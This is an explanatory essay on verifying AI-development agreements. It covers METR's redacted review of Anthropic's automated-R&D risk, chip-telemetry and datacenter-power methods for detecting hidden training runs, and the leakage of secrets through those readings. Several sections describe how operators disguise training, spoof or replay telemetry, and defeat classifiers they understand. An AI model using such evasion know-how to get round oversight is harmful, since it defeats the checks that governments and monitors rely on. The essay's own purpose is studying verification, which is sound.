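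The same study shows how an accurate label can conceal the underlying figure. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the fuller version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two was plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The label "less than two" would be correct for either 1.97 or 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

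Outsiders find it even harder to test rival explanations. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than other causes, such as hiring. It put AI's share at roughly 80% by October 2026, but outsiders cannot see some of the evidence it used to weigh these explanations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

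In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, writes that readers will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. She wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views, which would also help readers tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. METR's study of Anthropic's research falls short of this standard. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

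A statement about redactions can help readers judge whether the evidence they see is complete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to take METR's word for this. But a false statement would be a plain lie, which someone at METR or one of the companies might expose, whereas a poor choice of evidence is easy to excuse.

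### The host's trust runs the other way

All of this concerns what the recipient has to believe. The host (the operator, or the state where the data originate) worries instead that the intermediary will leak what it sees. An intermediary can be good at interpreting data but bad at keeping it secret, or the reverse. For example, an inspector whose findings are always correct may sell the data afterwards.

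The host therefore wants to limit what the intermediary learns, keeps and sends out, while the recipient wants evidence that the intermediary worked from the real record and applied the agreed filter. Giving the host control over what is sent out, as Anthropic's right to redact did, only partly addresses the host's concern, because METR's staff still know what they read. It also adds to the recipient's concern.

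### How much a filter can keep and how much it can hide

Information theory sets a limit on every step after the measurement. Let *V* be whether a violation took place, *S* a secret, *X* the original record and *Y* whatever the recipient gets. The mutual information between *V* and *Y* is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *V*:

*I*(*V*;*Y*) = *H*(*V*) − *H*(*V*|*Y*)

*H*(*V*) is the uncertainty before the recipient sees *Y*, and *H*(*V*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Both are in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. If *Y* is computed from *X* alone, perhaps with some random noise added, the data-processing inequality states that

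*I*(*V*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*V*;*X*) and *I*(*S*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*X*)

Processing cannot increase the information a record contains about the violation or the secret unless it adds information from elsewhere. Calibration coefficients, for example, can make a record more informative because they were not already in it. Processing can also make a pattern easier for people to see, but a recipient with the full record could have done the same processing.

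A good filter keeps *I*(*V*;*Y*) high and *I*(*S*;*Y*) low. If the four jobs in the invented example are equally likely, *V* and *S* (here the size of the model) each start with one bit of uncertainty, and the filters compare as follows:

| What the recipient gets | Bits about the violation | Bits about the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 1 | 1 |
| First and third readings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
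| Average | 0 | 1 |
| Highest minus lowest | 1 | 0 |
| Any reading above 90? | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The figure of 0.31 bits is the average reduction in uncertainty across the two possible answers. A "yes" occurs a quarter of the time and leaves no uncertainty. A "no" occurs three quarters of the time and lowers the chance of a violation from one half to one third, which leaves 0.92 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.69 bits, down from 1 bit before the answer. The average load is the worst filter on the list because it reveals the secret completely and gives no information about the violation, yet an operator might offer this kind of summary as a harmless compromise.

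The difference between the highest and lowest readings is an ideal filter here only because the example was built that way. The inequality limits what any filter can deliver but does not show whether a good one exists. That depends on how the secret and the violation are related. If the secret determines whether there was a violation, *V* can be computed from *S*, and the same inequality gives *I*(*S*;*Y*) ≥ *I*(*V*;*Y*), so any output that reveals something about the violation also leaks something about the secret. Suppose a rule caps the number of operations in a training run, and the exact number is secret. A truthful answer to "Was it over the cap?" must reveal something about the number, but at most one bit. Ten such questions with well-chosen caps could place the number in one of 1,024 ranges.

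Anthropic's redactions suggest that evidence and secrets can be closely linked. In the company's view, much of the evidence most useful to METR for judging the pace of research would also help a competitor. Cutting a whole passage removes both the evidence and the secrets. A better filter might have kept more of the evidence, as the Claude review argued about the redacted incident, but an outsider who has seen only the redacted version cannot tell how much more.

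A host also cannot judge each disclosure on its own. Suppose the recipient in the example learns that the highest and lowest readings differ by 40. This shows that the job was forbidden, but not how large the model was. Learning only that the highest reading was 80 would not reveal the size either, because a large model on permitted work and a small one on forbidden work both reach 80. Together, the two facts show that the model was small.

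The recipient has a problem with the ideal filter too, because its perfect score assumes that the four jobs in the table are the only possibilities. Suppose that a small model is doing permitted work and the meter briefly malfunctions, giving 60, 60, 100, 60. The highest and lowest readings again differ by 40, as they would in a violation. An analyst who received only the number 40 would have no reason to ask about the meter, whereas one with the full record would see a single strange reading in an otherwise steady series and ask about it.

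## Chip telemetry

AI chips have built-in meters, and engineers call their readings telemetry. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once, and most of the GPUs that cloud companies rent out come from the American company NVIDIA. A GPU measures its own power draw and temperature so that it can slow down before it overheats. Operators use the same measurements to find faulty hardware and idle capacity.

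Programs usually obtain chip telemetry through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine NVML counters, which every NVIDIA GPU since the 2016 generation provides. They are the share of time the processor was busy, the share of time its memory was busy, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the amounts of data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip.

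At that rate, one GPU produces about 780,000 numbers a day, less than a tenth of what a three-channel seismic station produces. A site with 100,000 GPUs would produce 78 billion. At four bytes each, that is about 310 gigabytes a day before compression, or ten times the daily traffic of the test-ban data centre in Vienna. Two governments could easily exchange and store that much.

### Who handles a reading

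A power reading begins at a sensor on the chip or its circuit board. Firmware, the software NVIDIA builds into the GPU, converts the sensor's signal into watts. The driver, which NVIDIA writes but the operator installs, collects the number and makes it available through NVML. A program the operator controls then requests the number, stores it and sends it on. Both NVIDIA and the operator being monitored have therefore handled a "raw" reading before a foreign government receives it.

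Some counters are already summaries when they are first recorded. NVIDIA defines GPU utilization as the share of the last sampling period in which at least one program was running on the chip. A reading of 100% can mean that the whole chip was busy, or that a small program ran continuously on a small part of it. A recipient cannot tell which from the reading, because nobody stored the detail.

An operator who controls the software can replace the readings with invented ones or with a recording from a day of permitted work. The seismic network uses signatures and neighbouring stations to guard against this, but no neighbouring station can measure the temperature of a chip inside someone else's datacenter.

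### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine and ask whether an outsider could use them to tell if a GPU is training a model. A treaty that restricted training but allowed inference would depend on the answer. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to large datacenter chips. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the GPU was doing.

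Their classifier takes 30 seconds of readings and calculates 166 quantities from them, such as the average power, the variation in memory use, and whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. It passes these to 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, which vote on whether the GPU was training. It doesn't need the code, the training data or the model's weights.

| Test | Correctly classified |
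|---|---|
| All runs together, ordinary and disguised | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, average of 18 families | 95.2% |
| The same, plus two families designed with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises on several GPUs at once | 99.6–100% |
| Hardest of the 20 families | 42.6% |

The headline figure of 98.2% comes from runs that the researchers had held back, but the classifier had generally learned from other runs with the same disguise. For the remaining rows, they held back one whole family of disguises at a time, which is closer to what a verifier would face. The classifier missed five of the 20 families more than a tenth of the time. Once it had learned from examples of a family, it caught that family every time.

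The hardest family came from an evader who knew how the classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. Between states, it might be normal. The test-ban secretariat must disclose its methods to any party that asks, and a government would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on a program it had never been allowed to examine. This is a good argument for sharing the readings themselves. Each government could then run its own classifier, kept secret from the operator, and rerun it on old records after improving it.

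Training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing the text, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight. An operator can spread this extra computation over time but can't avoid it, which helps the verifier. But the nine counters don't measure the amount of text processed, so an operator could claim that high energy use came from serving more customers.

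Other simple measures have the same weakness. In a separate test on one type of datacenter GPU, 101 of 286 non-training workloads had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. The classifier therefore depends heavily on how the readings change from second to second. A government that received only hourly averages would miss most of this evidence.

False alarms would be a practical problem at a large site. The classifier labelled 3.1% of non-training windows as training. If 100,000 GPUs were doing only permitted work and the errors were spread evenly, about 3,000 would be flagged at any moment. A verifier would have to combine evidence over many hours and chips, or set a stricter threshold and miss more violations. The error rate in a real datacenter is unknown, because Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, trained no model with more than 70 billion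 weights, and did not test services that answer many users at once.

Even a perfect classifier would answer a narrow question. Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a site has 100,000 chips that can each perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Reaching the cap would take

10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days.

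If the readings show only a week of training, the site cannot have broken the cap on its own in that time. A verifier who sees a month of training in the readings still can't tell whether the operator trained one large model or several small ones.

### Detailed counters cost much more

NVIDIA also provides far more detailed counters for programmers who want to speed up their code. For each small step of a job, these record how many arithmetic operations the chip performed and how many bytes it loaded. WAVE, a research system with code on sept-usc's *Wave* page, uses them to check claims about a model's size.

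The method works because the number of operations in each step depends on the model's dimensions. When a cloud company has promised a customer a model of at least a certain size, WAVE searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same counts. If it finds one, the company has not proved its claim. A country promised access to a rival's best model could use a check like this to detect a much smaller substitute.

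Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies types of inference with 87 to 93% accuracy. They also report that collecting these counters adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes one second takes 13 to 54 seconds. An operator could therefore run such a check for a few moments at a time, but not continuously. Counters that can confirm a model's size also reveal something about that size, which the operator may regard as secret.

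### Are the coarse readings safe to share?

The nine counters contain no code, data or weights, so Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving, but this doesn't account for what an analyst might infer from them. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify AI models using only two of the nine, power and temperature. They considered a spy who rents part of a cloud GPU while another customer runs a model on another part. The sensors measure the whole chip, so the spy can see the effect of the other customer's work without administrator rights.

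The researchers made 100 recordings of each model, each covering two minutes of inference at about seven readings a second, and trained a program to recognize the patterns. The program identified the right family 89% of the time on average for eight public language models from four families, and 84.75% of the time on average for vision models. It also distinguished models within a family by the number of layers or attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer), with 100% accuracy in the families tested. Running other jobs on the chip at the same time reduced the accuracy only slightly.

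Identifying an unknown design spread over thousands of chips would be much harder than identifying the models in this experiment. The program chose from a short list of models it already had data on. Four of the eight language models belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time, and one of the perfect scores came from a choice between only two models. All the models were small by current standards and fitted on a single GPU. Still, the experiment shows that a record can carry information about a model's design without containing any part of the model.

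The weights themselves seem safe from this kind of analysis. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, concludes that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of them. (A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as power draw.)

Chip telemetry exposes other secrets more. The memory reading gives an upper bound on a model's size, since 70 billion weights at two bytes each need 140 gigabytes. Utilization over a few months would show how busy a company was, when it started a large project and how often its hardware failed. If a military agency used the site, a rival might be more interested in a sudden rise in activity during a crisis than in any treaty violation.

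When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry in security-sensitive uses. An operator with valuable models would therefore have a security reason to turn off the record that a verifier needs.

Filtering the readings might hide some of an operator's secrets while keeping some of the evidence a monitor needs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can first separate AI from other work, then training from inference. The second stage uses only the shape and rhythm of the power and memory readings, not their absolute levels, so an operator could perhaps share a rescaled record that hides the size of the model. But the first stage requires the absolute levels, and Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the shape of a power trace also varies with a model's design. Less frequent readings might help too, but Rahman and Tajdari leave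 other sampling rates to future work. Nobody can responsibly call the nine counters safe for a rival state to keep until someone tests both detection and leakage on the same large-scale records.

### NVIDIA as a trusted intermediary

NVIDIA has the best-developed system for collecting chip telemetry across borders. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several sites. On 30 November 2026 it made the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, and that its records of each chip's identity and location are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The stated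 aim is to combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and the software does not check what the chips compute.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the software estimates location partly from communication delays. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. Timing replies to servers in several places narrows down the chip's location.

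*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines timed messages along with inspections, satellite positioning and other alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained its conclusions to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). A suitable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed messages met all four criteria. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. Even so, CSET warns that timed messages have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects location checks to raise smugglers' costs and produce leads for investigators, with inspectors following up.

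The report also recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA would have one because it would be reporting on its own customers. Outsiders also depend on NVIDIA to learn what its chips can do. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But according to Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, NVIDIA representatives had privately told him that the company could meet it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

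In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical evidence with the summons. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and replies that the bill does not require any mechanism that could disable a chip.

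That reply may satisfy an American customer, but a Chinese operator would want to know what the firmware actually does, and a clause in an American bill can't show that. An operator that can't read the telemetry can't tell whether it reports a chip's location or information about the operator's customers. A government could therefore reasonably ask for the right to read any telemetry that leaves its datacenters, just as the hosts of seismic stations can read the stations' data.

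Vendors also have commercial reasons to want more data. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) proposes that chip designers collect detailed counter data from many users' GPUs to improve future designs. According to the paper, existing tools give users no privacy-preserving way to share this data with manufacturers.

Location has one advantage over the other readings because the recipient uses its own clock to measure how long the chip takes to reply. Two rival governments could each run servers and time the same chip's replies. They would still need proof that the replies came from that chip and not from another one nearby.

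### What a signature from the chip would add

Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about what software it runs or what it has measured, could supply that proof. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines this number with its reading and signs both with a private key stored inside it. An old recording would fail because it would contain the wrong random number.

Rahman and Tajdari say that their method needs three protections before anyone could use it against an operator who controls the software. The monitoring program must get its readings from a source that the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign those readings so that nobody can substitute different ones or replay old ones on the way to the verifier. Hardware must confirm that the monitoring program, including the classifier, is the agreed version. Some NVIDIA chips already offer related protections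 under the name Confidential Computing, but mainly to keep a customer's data secret from the machine's owner.

If all three worked, the operator could no longer quietly rewrite its own readings. The vendor would become more important, though, because it designs the sensor, writes the firmware and usually issues the keys. A vendor working for one government could produce false readings with valid signatures. China would have to trust NVIDIA not to do this, and the United States would have to trust Huawei, NVIDIA's Chinese competitor in AI chips. Having both governments inspect the design and sign the firmware would reduce the problem, provided factories built the chips as designed.

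Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the main security issue for location checks is protecting the private key, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state that has the hardware in its own buildings. They also expected that classifying a chip's work from measures such as power would be difficult against such an opponent. Rahman and Tajdari's later results suggest that this expectation about classification was somewhat pessimistic, but only if the readings are authentic.

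A verifier cannot use signatures to detect chips that send no readings. If a site declares 90,000 chips and has 100,000, the telemetry from the declared chips may still be complete and correct. To find the other 10,000, the verifier needs sales records, inspections or a measurement of the whole building.

A signature also doesn't show that the sensor is accurate, but an independent meter can help check this. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into an inexpensive smart plug and compared its readings with the GPU's own reports during 49 workloads. For the undisguised workloads, each additional watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the wall. The plug also picked up power use that the GPU's telemetry had missed. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some of the disguises.

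## Power draw, from a single chip to a whole facility

The smart plug in that experiment was cheap and slow, but the operator's software could not change its readings. A verifier can get the same advantage at a datacenter by putting its own meter on the supply cables, because the readings then never pass through NVIDIA's firmware, the driver or any program the operator runs.

To protect the meter, Baker and colleagues suggest packaging that shows signs of tampering, cameras, and checks for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. The operator also has to worry that a sealed box from a rival state might contain more than a power meter. Baker and colleagues propose two measures that the IAEA already uses: the operator may inspect a random sample of the devices, and inspectors read the logs on site while the owner watches. These measures would protect the operator, but if the logs never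 left the site, no rival state would have a copy to analyse.

A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole datacenter. Measuring each chip separately gives smaller errors, but might require redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors between the chips and their power supplies.

### Why training produces a cycle

In each iteration of a large training run, the chips compute how to adjust the weights for a batch of examples, then exchange results so that they all continue with the same model. Computing takes more power than exchanging results, and the chips switch between the two at the same time, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The rate of this cycle is the run's iteration cadence.

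*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses figures from published measurements, in which the computing phase fills 55 to 80% of each training iteration and power drops by roughly 30% while the chips communicate. Inference has no such common rhythm, because servers add and drop users' requests at every step.

The cycle is easier to see in a large facility than on one chip. If 10,000 chips raise and lower their power together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they vary independently, their ups and downs mostly cancel, and the total swing is only about 100 times as large (√10,000). When a single A100, an older NVIDIA datacenter chip, was used for training, its draw of about 370 watts changed by only a few watts over the cycle because it had no other chips to wait for.

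### One chip, ten million readings a second

A faster meter can pick out the separate steps within an iteration. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables that feed one NVIDIA H200. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so nobody has to cut them. It took ten million readings a second (10 MHz) for five seconds at a time.

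They made 930 such recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work, including an idle chip. The AI work covered 17 public language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. As in the telemetry study, a classifier first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. Its 30 inputs describe the shape and rhythm of the signal, and none depends on the absolute level of power. It labelled 97% of recordings correctly on models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

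Nearly all of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and the steps of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. When the researchers reduced the recordings to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95%. Training is easiest to recognize when the chip updates the weights. The speed of the chip's memory limits this step, so its power draw dips briefly.

Thinning the data greatly reduces storage. At two bytes a reading, the full recording from one chip would fill about 1.7 terabytes a day, and recordings from 100,000 chips would fill 170 petabytes a day. Thinned to 38,000 readings a second, one chip would still produce 6.6 gigabytes a day, and 100,000 chips would produce about 2,000 times as much data as the chip telemetry from a site of the same size.

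Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. To simulate an unfamiliar disguise, they trained the classifier on three of the four and tested it on the fourth. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under each of three disguises when held out, and between 48 and 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

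That improvement warrants some caution, because the researchers devised the rule for the hardest disguise after seeing what the classifier had missed. They also set its threshold to cause no extra false alarms on their own recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had held back. A verifier could apply the new rule to old cases only if it had kept the recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all their recordings, so any government can try its own methods on them.

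The experiment covered a single chip. Its inference workloads processed prompts without generating text, which is much of what a commercial service does. Installing probes on individual chips would also require physical access and probably a permanent presence at the site.

### A whole facility, a few readings a second

Kimpson and colleagues studied a more modest arrangement, with one meter on the supply to a rack or a building. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. In the simulation, either a large training run or inference takes up 90% of the computing load, and smaller training jobs make up the rest. The verifier has to tell whether the main job is training or inference.

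An obvious method is to look for a sharp peak at one frequency. It works if the cadence is steady, but real cadences drift. One slow chip delays all the others, network links become congested, and even the time of day changes the speed by 1 or 2%. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, which follows a tone as its pitch changes:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
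2. For each frame, calculate the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and compare each one with the median.
3. Choose one frequency in each frame so that together they form the best path. The path earns points for strong frequencies and loses points for jumps.

The score of the best path is

*V* = (1/*n*) × max(Σ*L* − Σ*d*)

Here *n* is the number of frames, *L* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen frequency's strength to the median, and *d* is the number of frequency steps (each 1/16 Hz) since the previous frame. The program reports training if *V* exceeds about 0.91. A perfectly steady cycle reaches this score when it is about 2.5 times as strong as the median, since e<sup>0.91</sup> ≈ 2.5.

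With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of windows, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the cadence drifted widely. A search for a fixed peak detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% when the cadence typically drifted by 0.4 Hz. Two governments using different methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same trace.

If each five-minute window had a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run that score at least as high. They convert *p* to 1/(2√*p*), multiply the results together as the day goes on, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with *p* = 1 halves the product, and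 one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by five, so five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01 are enough to raise an alarm. In theory the chance of ever raising an alarm at an honest site stays below 0.1%, provided that one window's errors don't make the next window's more likely. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

The researchers also tried eight types of disguise at 46 settings in all. In 43 of them, the tracker still caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows. The most effective disguise they found hid 73% of the windows, but the combined test caught 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up over time, so this test would probably never have flagged them, even with longer monitoring.

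In an experiment with a language model, a run disguised this well needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings. The model had only 30 million weights, so the extra computation needed for a frontier model could be quite different. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might also be willing to use nearly twice the computation.

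### What averaging does to the cycle

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell from nearly 100% to 33%. At 20 readings a second with one-second averages, it fell to 32%. (Some meters filter out fast changes before sampling, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover all the cadences in the search.)

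A short calculation shows why half a second makes such a difference. If a cycle repeats *f* times a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the fraction of the cycle's amplitude that remains is

|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

At a cadence of 0.9 Hz, π*f*τ is 1.41 for half-second averages, and the fraction is 0.99/1.41, or about 70%. For one-second averages, π*f*τ is 2.83 and the fraction is 0.31/2.83, or 11%. A half-second average covers less than half a cycle, so some readings fall mostly in the high phase and others mostly in the low one. A one-second average covers nearly a whole cycle, so the two phases almost cancel.

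With fifteen-minute averages, a common interval for electricity billing, π*f*τ is about 2,545. A sine never exceeds 1, so at most about 1/2,545 of the amplitude remains, or under 0.04%. A meter that saves only these averages therefore keeps no raw data for deciding whether the site was training.

Sharing the data is a small problem by comparison. Twenty power readings a second produce 1.7 million numbers a day, about a sixth of what a three-channel seismic station produces. Governments could exchange the full power trace of every large datacenter in the world without much trouble.

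### What a cycle does not prove

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, which sources other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on simulated loads that were not training, including a scientific program with a similar cycle, user requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a faulty-looking oscillation from a power controller. All three classifiers labelled these loads as training at least 97% of the time.

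Honest operators could therefore face accusations. Gravitational-wave observatories also have to distinguish real signals from interference by their own equipment, so they keep lists of the frequencies that equipment produces. A verifier could compile such a list for each datacenter, though it would need access to the hardware. A state with the full power trace could also compare it with the operator's explanation.

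A treaty that permits small training runs creates a further problem, because small runs produce cycles too. The tracker doesn't measure a run's size or show which of several runs produced the cycle.

The simulation may also make the verifier's task look easier than it is. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but nobody has checked it in detail against facility-scale recordings, which are proprietary. The researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with measured power. They also left out large energy stores, such as batteries, which can smooth a datacenter's load before it reaches the meter. Operators may install these to help the electricity grid, not to hide anything, but the verifier would then need a second meter between the store and the chips.

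### Why watts don't count operations

Power might seem a natural way to check a cap on computation, since every operation uses some energy. The total power is

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *F* is the number of operations a second, *r* is the energy each one takes, and *P*<sub>0</sub> covers everything else, such as idle chips and cooling. The meter shows only *P*. If 200 watts go into arithmetic, the chip could be doing 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at 2 picojoules each, or four times as many at half a picojoule.

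In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much *r* varies on an A100. The same multiplication of two tables of numbers used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. The format of the numbers made the most difference, because arithmetic on short, less precise numbers uses less energy. The values of the numbers changed energy use by a further factor of almost two. Within one 16-bit format, energy use still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

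From these ranges they calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record cannot rule out. They express it as a share of what the chip could have done in the same time using the declared number format. If declared work takes up a fraction *h* of that capacity, then

β = min[*h*(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>)/*r*<sub>hidden</sub> + *b*, (1 − *h*)γ]

The first term is a limit on energy. The verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work should have taken, so other work that uses at least *r*<sub>hidden</sub> per operation could go unnoticed. The small term *b* reflects similar uncertainty about *P*<sub>0</sub>. The second term is a limit on time, since hidden work must fit into the remaining capacity. The factor γ is 2 here because an A100 can run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

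With *r*<sub>hidden</sub> = 0.51 picojoules and *b* = 0.26, the worst case for the verifier comes at *h* = 0.42, where the two limits meet:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 0.58 × 2 ≈ 1.16

So in the worst case, the verifier cannot use the record to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. This assumes the verifier has already confirmed the declared work and its number format by other means.

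1.16 is an upper bound, because it combines the least favourable value of every quantity, and there may be no real program that reaches them all at once. The researchers therefore also measured pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In one pair, the second run contained hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information would tighten the limit. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it:

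| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a measured language-model workload | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead is not that of a cold, idle chip | 0.059 |

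The second row is not yet achievable. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator's chip ran at, because clock speed affects voltage and therefore energy use. No deployable method can establish that speed, and without it β stays near 1. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute, so 0.059 describes what verifiers might achieve if several other methods worked.

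These percentages matter at the scale of a treaty. The 100,000-chip site described earlier would need 11.6 days at full capacity to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Hidden work would take 28 days at 41% of capacity and about 196 days at 5.9%. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s through the chips' own power counters. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which would loosen the limit. Nobody has yet worked out β for a facility with many chips.

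Baker and colleagues describe a way to avoid converting watts into operations. The meter only has to show when chips are active. The verifier counts the active chip-hours and compares them with the number the declared work should have taken. This depends on a good estimate of efficiency, which can be anything from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's peak speed. If an operator declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> a second, the run should take about 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% efficiency, which is common in training. An honest operator who managed only 40% would use 6.9 million, and the extra 1.4 million would look like undeclared work.

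### What the same readings give away

Like chip telemetry, readings from an external power meter can reveal confidential information about a model. How much they reveal depends largely on how often the meter takes them.

| Readings | Use to a verifier | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands a second, from each chip | Separates training, inference and other work | Layers and dimensions of the model |
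| 2 to 20 a second, from the facility | Shows a steady, training-like cycle | Computation per iteration, interruptions |
| Fifteen-minute averages | Shows busy and quiet periods | When large projects start and end |
| Annual totals | Gives a rough idea of the site's scale | Growth in capacity |

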